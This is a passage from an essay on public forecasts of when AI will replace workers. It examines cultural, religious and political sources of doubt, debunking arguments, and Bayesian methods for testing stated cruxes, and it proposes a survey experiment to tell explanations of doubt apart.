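Countries differ much more in how people feel about AI than in how many expect it to take their jobs. According to Stanford HAI, people in China are among the most excited about AI and fewer than half are nervous about it, while North Americans tend to be less excited and more nervous. Yet S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) found that about half of internet users in both China and the United States thought AI might replace their jobs. If feelings about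 AI determined forecasts, people in the two countries should have given very different answers.

In India and South Korea, two-thirds of internet users told S&P that AI might replace their jobs. But in another survey, which Stanford HAI describes, more than 60% of respondents in these countries expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. People may expect to lose one job and find another, or expect the new jobs to go to someone else.

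The wording of a question can affect the answers as much as the country where it is asked. In 2025, Ipsos asked people in 30 countries whether AI would replace their current job within five years. Just over a third said this was very or somewhat likely, and 56% said it was not. S&P asked only whether AI "might" replace people's jobs.

People's exposure to AI at work also varies by country. In a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people, more than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. An office worker in Mumbai may therefore have seen AI do far more than one in Brussels. The real gap is probably smaller, because online surveys in poorer countries reach mainly educated people in cities. In other data from the same report, people in richer countries use AI more.

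How soon AI replaces workers can also depend on the country. An employer in a country with strict dismissal laws may have to keep workers long after AI can do their jobs, while a competitor elsewhere replaces its staff within months. If people in the first country expect replacement in 2045 and those in the second in 2035, both groups could be right about their own countries.

### Religion and the soul

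Someone who believes that human minds are immaterial might conclude that no machine can think. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing discussed a version of this objection in which thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God gives to people but not to machines. Turing replied that an all-powerful God could give a machine a soul.

The belief that minds are immaterial affects forecasts about a job only if the job might need such a mind. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that minds are immaterial and thinks there is a 10% chance that, if they are, bookkeeping can't be done well without one. She should then see a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that AI can't do bookkeeping well for this reason. If she would otherwise give AI a 50% chance of replacing human bookkeepers by 2035, she should lower that to about 46%. For hospital chaplains, she might think the chance that the job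 needs an immaterial mind is 80% instead of 10%, which would lower her forecast from 50% to 14%.

In *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), two Vatican departments draw on a religious view of the mind to argue that AI lacks the full breadth of human intelligence. They also warn against using technology to replace human work, which suggests they think machines could do at least some of it.

Religious people do not seem to distrust science in general either. Kahan's *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance* found that support for science hardly varied with how religious people were in American surveys from 2006 to 2012. But people can support scientific research and still doubt a particular forecast. A better study would ask the same people whether they believe in a soul and when they expect AI to replace most workers.

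### Politics, and why knowledge can divide people

Americans' opinions of AI divide less neatly by party than their opinions on many other subjects. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) concludes that AI is not a polarised issue, although Democrats and Republicans differ in how far they trust scientists to consider the public's interests. Stanford HAI reports that party made no significant difference to whether people thought federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough.

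The political side that is more wary of AI also seems to have changed. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) found in five survey experiments that conservatives trusted AI less and felt less comfortable with it. They attributed this to how conservatives perceive risk. But in 2026 more Democrats than Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. These surveys asked different questions, but if wariness really has moved from right to left, a lasting conservative dislike of risk cannot be the main cause.

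AI may still become a more partisan issue. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, July 2026) describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* which found that North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divisions. The study suggests that politicians could easily exploit these divisions.

Climate change shows how an issue can divide people once it becomes part of their political identity. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues tested Americans on their knowledge of science and their skill with numbers. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Do people with higher levels of “science aptitude” see more risk* reports that people who were more worried about climate change averaged 12.3, almost the same as the 12.6 averaged by people who were less worried. The averages were similar because two opposite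 trends cancelled out. Higher scores went with more concern among people who favoured equality and collective responsibility, but with less concern among people who favoured traditional authority and individual freedom.

Kahan argues that people have more to gain from agreeing with their friends than from being right about the climate. One person's opinion has no noticeable effect on global temperatures, but she can lose friends by holding an opinion they dislike. People who know more science are also better at finding reasons to hold the opinion their group expects. Other researchers have found much weaker evidence that this happens with other disputed scientific questions.

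A double standard could produce such a division. Suppose a reader starts at 50% on some claim and reads equally strong arguments for and against it. She likes the arguments in favor, so she multiplies her odds by 3 for each of them but divides by only 1.1 for each argument against. After one argument on each side, her odds are 3 ÷ 1.1, or about 2.7, which is a probability of 73%. After five on each side, she is more than 99% sure. A reader with the opposite preferences would end up below 1%. The two move further apart as they read more, even though the evidence is balanced.

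Most scientific questions do not divide people this way. In a 2014 survey of 1,800 Americans, Kahan found a strong negative correlation (−0.65) between conservative views and concern about global warming, but almost none between political views and concern about artificial sweeteners or nanotechnology. He warns that researchers who study only controversial subjects will see motivated reasoning or "science denial" everywhere, because they never check whether their explanation also predicts controversies that did not happen. Anyone who attributes doubts about AI timelines to fear should likewise explain why many people readily accept other frightening claims about AI, such as that it could threaten human survival.

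Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether Kahan's finding holds for AI timelines, but the Future of Life Institute's survey gives a rough indication. In that survey, 59% of the least informed people and 86% of the best informed expected expert-level AI. If the sample contained two political groups of equal size, at least 72% of the best informed in each group would have to expect it, because the share in the other group cannot exceed 100%. If 59% of the least informed in each group also expected it, better-informed people in both groups would be more likely to expect expert-level AI, unlike in the climate study. But the least informed people in the two groups may have had different expectations, and the question was not about dates.

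### Bias or a different starting point

Cultural differences in forecasts may reflect real experience rather than bias. Someone who spent her working life in Shenzhen saw a group of towns and villages become a city of more than 17 million people, while someone who worked in a quiet market town may have seen little change except in the shops. Their experiences gave them different base rates for how fast the world can change.

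Two people who start with different forecasts can move further apart after seeing the same evidence, even if neither is biased. Suppose one starts with a 10% chance that AI will replace most workers by 2040 and the other starts with 50%. Both then see a demonstration that they consider three times as likely if this will happen as if it won't. The first forecast rises to 25% and the second to 75%, so the gap widens from 40 to 50 percentage points. A researcher who looked only at the gap might conclude that one of them had ignored the evidence, although both tripled their odds.

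Two people could change their views in opposite directions after the same company announcement without being biased, if one of them thought companies show off most when their research is going badly. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out in 2020 that many studies of political bias cannot separate motivated reasoning from differences in what people already believed. The clearest sign of bias is a double standard, such as accepting a company's test when AI fails it but rejecting the same test when AI passes.

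People across the political spectrum fail to update on evidence. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies by researchers who had defended opposing theories about which people are most rigid. The studies measured how far 6,181 Americans moved towards evidence about political claims, such as whether the economy does better under Democratic presidents. Conservatives were very slightly more rigid than liberals. If that difference holds generally, a randomly chosen conservative will be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time. People with extreme views were only slightly more rigid than moderates. A person's politics are therefore poor evidence of how she will respond to a new result about AI.

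### Discrediting a belief by explaining it

Philosophers call an attempt to discredit a belief by explaining its cause a debunking argument. Guy Kahane describes its general form in "Evolutionary Debunking Arguments" (2011). Applied to Martin, the invented translator who finds it unbearable to think that AI will soon replace human workers, it goes like this:

1. Martin believes that AI will never replace translators because this belief comforts him.
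2. Whether a belief is comforting has nothing to do with whether it is true.
3. Martin's belief is therefore unjustified.

Even if both premises are true, AI might never replace translators. The argument removes a reason to believe Martin without giving a reason to think he is wrong.

The first premise is also hard to establish, because Martin's belief may rest on more than comfort. He argues that hospitals need a person to take responsibility for the translation of a consent form. One way to test the premise is to imagine that he has retired on a good pension and no longer cares what happens to translators. If he would still find the argument convincing, his belief does not depend on the comfort it gives him.

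Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. A dream is poor evidence about molecules, but chemists could test the structure in other ways. Employers and hospitals can likewise examine Martin's argument about consent forms, whatever led him to it.

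Motives matter more when a listener has to rely on the speaker. If Martin just says that AI will never translate well enough, his fear is a good reason to give his word less weight. It also matters if he searched for arguments on one side only. Each argument he found may be sound, but there may be arguments on the other side that he doesn't mention.

The writer C. S. Lewis invented the word "Bulverism" in 1941 for the habit of assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining what led him to his mistake. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Ezekiel's mother replied that her husband said so only because he was a man. Rosenberg does not quite do this, because he first gave evidence that AI was still improving. That evidence counts against people who think AI has stalled, but his diagnosis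 of denial could apply to almost anyone who expects slower change than he does.

### Believers have motives too

Anyone who explains doubt by motives should be willing to explain belief the same way. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor made it a rule for his field to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. If fear of losing a job can make someone doubt that AI will soon replace workers, hope of getting rich can make someone else believe it.

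Writers can use psychology to dismiss fear of AI as easily as doubt about it. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) argued that very smart people who warned about AI were paranoid, and called their paranoia "a form of cognitive bias owed to our evolved psychology". Eight years later, Rosenberg used psychology to dismiss people for not being alarmed enough. Neither diagnosis helps predict when AI will replace workers, because both would sound equally plausible whether that was five years away or fifty.

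People who expect AI to replace human workers soon have motives for believing it. Some own shares in AI companies. Others have built a reputation on an early forecast, or have friends and colleagues who would think them foolish for predicting 2060. Believing in an early date can also make people feel that their work is the most important in history.

Motives affect some people more than others. A salaried engineer with half her savings in AI shares has more at stake than a retired teacher who occasionally reads about AI. One person's motives can also conflict. The engineer may want AI to succeed quickly because she owns shares, but also want it to take longer because it could replace her. Knowing that she has motives is therefore not enough to predict whether her forecast is wrong, or in which direction.

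The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a more personal version of this problem in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). As a student at Oxford he came to believe in a distinction that philosophers at Harvard mostly rejected, and he later realised that he would probably have rejected it too if he had studied at Harvard. This disturbed him because he did not think Oxford had better evidence.

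A researcher in San Francisco who expects AGI by 2030 can ask herself what date she would expect if she had taken a job in Brussels. If it would be later, she should work out what she has learned in San Francisco that people in Brussels do not know. Unpublished test results, for example, would justify the difference. But if she can remember only that everyone around her seemed sure, she should move some way towards the later date. A sceptic in Brussels whose colleagues all laugh at early forecasts should ask himself the same question about San Francisco.

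## How to tell the explanations apart

Ingrid, Denise, Rafael and Martin, the four invented doubters, would all tell a pollster that AI will not replace most workers by 2030. Their answer alone doesn't show whether they lack information, distrust the forecasters, have a good argument or are protecting themselves from bad news. To find out, a researcher has to change one thing at a time and see whether the doubter's forecast changes. The table lists five ways of doing this and what each explanation predicts.

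| Explanation | New evidence the person accepts | Same evidence from another source | Stated objection removed | Question reworded, or repeated after a month | Reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Forecast moves | Little difference | Moves if the objection came from the gap in knowledge | Same answer until the person learns more | Person looks for evidence, then moves |
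| Source-based objection | Moves | Moves more for a source the person trusts | Moves | Same answer | Little change |
| Objection on the merits | Moves only if the evidence bears on the objection | Little difference | Moves | Same answer | Little change |
| Motive | Moves less than the person's own reasoning implies | Accepts whichever source gives the welcome answer | Stays, and a new objection appears | Same answer, unless the new wording is less threatening | Drops an answer given for show, keeps a sincere one |
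| Non-attitude | Moves easily, then drifts back | No pattern | No pattern | Answer changes | More "don't know" answers |

These are only tendencies, and each can fail.

### Where the predictions fail

If Ingrid is skeptical because she last used a chatbot in early 2023, watching a current system finish several hours of office work should change her forecast, no matter who shows it to her. But the demonstration may not help much if she is skeptical because she doesn't know how fast AI is improving.

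A change of forecast can mislead too, because a persuasive speaker can make people surer without informing them. In Kestin and Soares's study of a talk Soares gave at Harvard about AI and extinction, listeners who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares took this as a sign of genuine updating. Surveying the audience again a month later would at least show whether the change lasted.

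Denise distrusts AI companies, so she should respond more to a test result from a university than to the same result from the company that built the system. But so would someone who just prefers universities. To find out whether she is judging reliability or acting out of loyalty, a researcher could show her conflicting forecasts from a critic of AI with a poor forecasting record and a company scientist with a good one. If she sides with the critic, she is not judging the speakers by their records.

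Rafael, the engineer who thinks current training methods will not produce good judgement, can look stubborn when one of his two objections is answered. Suppose he gives AI a 5% chance of acquiring judgement by 2040 and, if it does, a 5% chance that employers will replace most workers by then. His forecast is therefore 0.25%. If AI acquired judgement tomorrow, his forecast should rise to 5%, twenty times as high, but a survey whose lowest answer is "under 10%" would show no change. Researchers should therefore ask for exact numbers and for every objection before they remove any of the objections.

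Martin, the translator, may believe what he says or may only be expressing how he feels. In 2017 Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's first inauguration and at Donald Trump's, and asked which had more people. About one in seven Trump voters picked the photograph of Trump's, which showed large empty spaces. Many of them were presumably expressing support for him. John Bullock and colleagues found in 2015 that paying people small amounts for correct answers considerably narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions. If money changes Martin's answer, he was partly expressing a feeling. If it doesn't, he believes what he says, but we still don't know whether he has a good reason to.

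The last row of the table is harder to apply than it looks, because people can defend opinions they do not hold. In a 2012 experiment, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had people rate moral statements on a questionnaire, then secretly reversed the meaning of some statements. When asked to explain their answers, about half the participants argued for the opposite of their original view on at least one statement. So people who give a fluent reason for doubting AI may not have had that doubt before the pollster asked. People may also repeat an earlier answer because they remember it, so it is better to ask again after a month than after a day.

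### Testing a stated reason

Suppose an architect thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will replace human workers by 2040, and says the obstacle is that AI loses track of long projects. She thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will reliably complete month-long projects by 2028, and says she would raise her forecast to 25% if that happened.

These numbers determine what she should say if it doesn't happen. Her present forecast has to be the average of her two possible future ones, weighted by how likely each is:

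10% = 30% × 25% + 70% × *x*

*x* = (10% − 7.5%) ÷ 70% ≈ 3.6%

Her estimate therefore has a 30% chance of rising by 15 points and a 70% chance of falling by about 6.4, so she expects it to move by 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 points on average. Learning for certain whether human-replacing AI will arrive by 2040 would move it by 18 points on average (a 10% chance of rising by 90 and a 90% chance of falling by 10). Learning about long projects would move it half as far, so the question about long projects is a very good crux.

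If she would stay at 10% either way, the expected movement is zero and her forecast doesn't depend on her stated reason. She may have a better reason that she hasn't mentioned, or no reason.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project on AI and extinction, a sceptic with the alias Eve gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 15% chance that severe AI-assisted cyberattacks would occur before 2030, according to *adversarial-collab*. If the attacks did occur, her extinction forecast would still be 3%. This would count against Eve only if she had given cyberattacks as a reason for her forecast.

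The arithmetic can also show that a person's forecasts are inconsistent. If the architect said that success with month-long projects would raise her forecast to 50%, the 30% chance of that success would alone contribute 30% × 50% = 15% to her current forecast, which is more than the 10% she started with. She would have to raise her current forecast or lower the 30%.

Some promises to change one's mind are consistent but mean little, because the event that would trigger them is so unlikely. A doubter might say he would raise his forecast from 10% to 90% if a robot rewired his house next week, which he gives a chance of one in a thousand. On average, he should expect his forecast to move by only 0.16 percentage points. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call unlikely events with large effects "red flags" and reserve the word "crux" for questions that should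 change a forecast a lot on average. Good cruxes are hard to find, and FRI's staff and participants developed only four of their roughly 250 ideas into questions for in-depth forecasts.

People can fail this test in good faith, because few ever practise this kind of arithmetic. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated what their participants would believe if a crux failed to occur, as above, instead of asking them. A researcher who asked for all four numbers would probably find many that don't fit together. She should show people the conflict and let them try again before she draws any conclusion.

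A single percentage can also leave out how much a person does not know. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of someone who knows that a die has a star on one side and none on two others, but knows nothing about the remaining three. The chance of rolling a star is then at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Likewise, the architect may write 10% when she means "somewhere between 3% and 40%". News about long projects could raise the lower end to 8% without changing her best guess, so it is worth asking for a range as well.

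The architect and the researcher also need to imagine the same event. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people who think AI is harmless expect most warning signs to appear only in a technical sense. The architect may picture a month-long project that an AI company picked because it suited the system, which would be a good reason not to change her view much. To avoid this, they could agree on how many projects the AI has to finish and have someone outside the company choose them.

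### Moving the goalposts

Suppose that AI does complete month-long projects reliably by 2028, and the architect agrees that it does. Her forecast is still 10%, but she now says the real obstacle is legal liability, because someone has to be held responsible if a building collapses.

Her earlier numbers imply that her forecast should be 25%. Returning to 10% would cut her odds from 1:3 to 1:9, so she needs evidence that is three times as likely if human-replacing AI won't arrive by 2040 as if it will. She might get such evidence from a year in which many firms used these systems and kept nearly all their staff. Liability law wouldn't count, because she knew about it in 2026 and had presumably allowed for it. If she had forgotten it, she can correct her forecast, but she should then look just as hard for forgotten reasons to raise it.

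People can change a test because they have learned that it was flawed. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess, as anyone could confirm by giving it another task. People who then stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence had a good reason, because a machine without it had passed.

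The architect could make a similar case if the systems that finish month-long projects turned out to need an engineer to divide up the work beforehand. She would have learned that AI can finish a project without being able to run it. But if she now considers the test worthless, she can't count AI's earlier failures on it as evidence either. If those failures were part of her reason for saying 10% in 2026, her forecast should rise, even though she has found a better test.

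Repeatedly changing objections counts against a doubter's judgement, even when each change is reasonable. If she gives each of three unrelated obstacles a 30% chance of being overcome by a certain date, she implies a 2.7% chance that all three will be. If all three are overcome by then, she is more likely to have underestimated AI than to have been that unlucky, so she should be less confident in the fourth obstacle she names.

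A skeptic who names a test and a date in advance will find it harder to evade the result. According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Arvind Narayanan did this in an interview, saying he would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Whether ChatGPT's newest agents meet his test depends on how many mistakes an assistant can make and still "work". It would be better if someone other than Narayanan or his critics judged this.

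### Stating the other side's case

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test", which a person passes by arguing for her opponents' view so well that they take her for one of their own. Brand, Brady and Stafford ran a version of this test in *The Ideological Turing Test* (2025) with 1,200 people in Britain, 200 on each side of disputes over Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. Half of them wrote three reasons that their own side might give and three that their opponents might give. A writer passed if her opponents agreed with her imitation at least as much as with arguments written by people on their own side.

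Brand and colleagues found that opponents understood each other well on all three subjects. People who passed were also less likely to call the other side ignorant, immoral or irrational.

To use the test on AI timelines, a researcher could ask doubters to explain why someone would expect AI to replace human workers by 2030, and have people who expect this rate the answers. Ingrid might write that such people are impressed by chatbots that sound clever, while Rafael might describe how quickly the time horizon has grown. Believers would probably rate Rafael's answer higher, which would suggest that Ingrid has not encountered the argument she rejects. Believers would also have to write as doubters. A believer who could offer only "I haven't tried the latest model" would fail if Rafael were the judge.

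The test checks only one kind of information, which is whether a person knows the other side's arguments. It reveals little about motives, because someone who doubts out of fear may still know the case for early dates well. A person can also pass by saying something every believer accepts, such as that AI is improving. Most people may pass anyway. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a study in which both parties' imitations were convincing, even though the 746 readers earned bonuses of up to $4 for telling real partisans from impostors. Motivated reasoning presumably still affects American politics, so passing the test doesn't rule it out.

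In a looser version of this test, FRI's sceptics and concerned participants each listed the best arguments for both sides, and they understood each other well. Rosenberg and colleagues found one mismatch. The sceptics often credited the concerned participants with the argument that people should be very careful about extreme dangers even if they are unlikely, but the concerned participants offered it much less often themselves. That argument is about how to act, so someone who thinks it is the main case for concern may not notice that the other side is also making a claim about how likely those dangers are. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another, so they would expect misreadings like this.

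### Sorting an argument into premises

People can also find out where they disagree by separating an argument's premises. Martin's argument about consent forms has a factual premise, that hospitals now want a person to take responsibility for a translation, and a causal one, that this will make them keep their translators. It also relies on a definition of "taking responsibility" and on the moral premise that a person *ought* to take it, which affects the forecast only if hospitals or lawmakers act on it. A manager who disputes the factual premise can settle the matter by calling a few hospitals, but this won't settle a dispute about the moral premise.

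Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to do this in *Why They Disagree* for guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, where many prominent people in AI have given long interviews. Two models independently extracted each guest's conclusions and premises, and a third combined the results. The December 2025 version sorted premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A September 2026 revision covers episodes up to March 2026 and puts forecasts in a separate category. The models then compared optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met, and looked for the "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others.

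In arguments about jobs, 47.8% of the root disagreements were about forecasts, 37.8% about causal premises and 6.7% about values. Only 7.5% were about present facts, although such facts made up about a third of the premises. Optimists mostly argued that automation moves people into higher-level work, or that new jobs have always replaced old ones. Some pessimists replied that AI breaks this pattern because it can do the thinking as well. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI or automation to eliminate jobs, but disagreed about whether the economy would correct the problem without government help.

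Factual premises caused less of the disagreement among these guests than they would have if missing facts were the main cause. But the people Fridman invites for long interviews about AI are much better informed than the public, so we can't infer much about Ingrid from this result. The study also sorted people by whether they were optimistic, not by whether they expect human-replacing AI soon. An optimist may think AI will do every existing job by 2035 and that people will find new ones. Only 37% of the optimist–pessimist pairs on jobs reached contradictory conclusions.

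The choice of categories also affects the result. The original abstract of *Why They Disagree* traced the dispute over jobs to causal premises about whether theories based on the past still apply, but forecasts come first in the revision. For scepticism about timelines, "they disagree about forecasts" nearly restates the question, so we still have to ask why their forecasts differ.

About three-quarters of the conclusions also depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, so the models had to guess it. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which suggests that the models usually understood what people said. The check does not show whether those arguments were the speakers' real reasons. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do, so the method cannot detect a motive.

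### An experiment that could separate them

None of these methods can show how common each explanation is in a population. For that, a researcher would need to run several of the table's tests on the same large sample.

She could begin by asking half the sample for the probability that by 2040 employers will use AI instead of people for most of the work people are paid to do in 2026. The other half would give the probability that people will still be doing most of it, and the two groups' averages should add up to about 100%. Everyone would take a short quiz on what AI can do, list all their objections, and answer the architect's crux questions about their main one.

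Participants would then be randomly split into three equal groups. One would watch a film about something unrelated. The other two would watch a film of a current AI system completing several hours of office work. One of these groups would be told that the company behind the system ran the test, and the other that a university did. Both would need to have run it, so that nobody is deceived. Half of all participants, chosen in a separate random draw, would be paid for accuracy. Forecasts for 2040 can't be checked soon, so the payment would have to depend on a related forecast, such as the share of American firms using AI a year later. Everyone would give their forecasts again after the film and once more a month later.

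If missing information explains much of the doubt, people with low quiz scores should change their views most, whichever institution ran the test. If people object to the source, the company's film and the university's should have different effects. If people doubt because of the arguments themselves, those who said AI cannot handle long tasks should change their views more than those who said firms adopt technology slowly. The group that saw the unrelated film would show how much answers change without relevant new information, which gives a measure of non-attitudes.

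Motives are the hardest to test, because a researcher can't randomly decide who has a job to lose, but she can change how bad the news is. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay did this with climate change in "Solution Aversion" (2014). When they described government regulation as the remedy, 22% of Republicans accepted a forecast of rising temperatures, compared with 55% who accepted the same forecast when the remedy was the free market. In a similar experiment on AI, half the participants could read about a plan to guarantee the wages of anyone whom AI replaces. If they expected replacement sooner than the other half did, doubts about replacement may be partly self-protective. They could also have reasoned that workers with a guarantee would resist AI less, so the researcher would need to ask about that too.

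Such a study would need about 1,570 people in each group, or 4,700 for the three films, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points on a question that divides people evenly. Finding out whether a film affects one half of the sample five points more than the other would take about four times as many people. Menon and Zhang, who told Americans different dates for transformative AI, had roughly 610 people per group.

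Nobody seems to have published an experiment that separates these explanations for doubts about AI timelines. Some parts of one exist, including Menon and Zhang's forecasts and FRI's crux questions, but they come from different people answering different questions.

### The same tests for believers

The sample should also include people who expect AI to replace human workers soon, because every explanation in the table could apply to them too. They may know nothing about hospitals, trust Sam Altman too much, own shares in Nvidia, or have said "five years" only because a pollster asked.

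Believers can name cruxes too. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within 2 to 10 years, and to become so capable that their objections no longer matter. Suppose a believer gives human-replacing AI an 80% chance by 2040 for this reason, and gives the loop a 70% chance of starting by 2035. If she would drop to 50% if the loop hadn't started by then, to be consistent she should rise to about 93% if it had. If she would say 80% either way, self-improvement isn't the basis of her forecast, just as long projects aren't the basis for an architect who stays at 10%.

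People who expect AGI early can also move the goalposts, by letting one date pass and naming another. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 90% chance by the end of 2030. She has put 40 percentage points on the four years in between. If 2026 ends without AGI, her chance for 2030 should fall to 80%, because those years hold 40 of the 50 points that remain. To keep saying 90%, she needs new evidence that AGI is close, just as the architect needed new evidence to go back to 10%.

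It helps if opponents agree on the test before either side sees the results. The rival researchers who worked with Bowes and colleagues on political rigidity registered their plans in advance and judged everyone by the same measure. Forecasters took a first step in this direction in November 2025, when Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article in which the two sides set out what they expect. Each side could now add what it would have to see in each of the next few years to move halfway towards the other.
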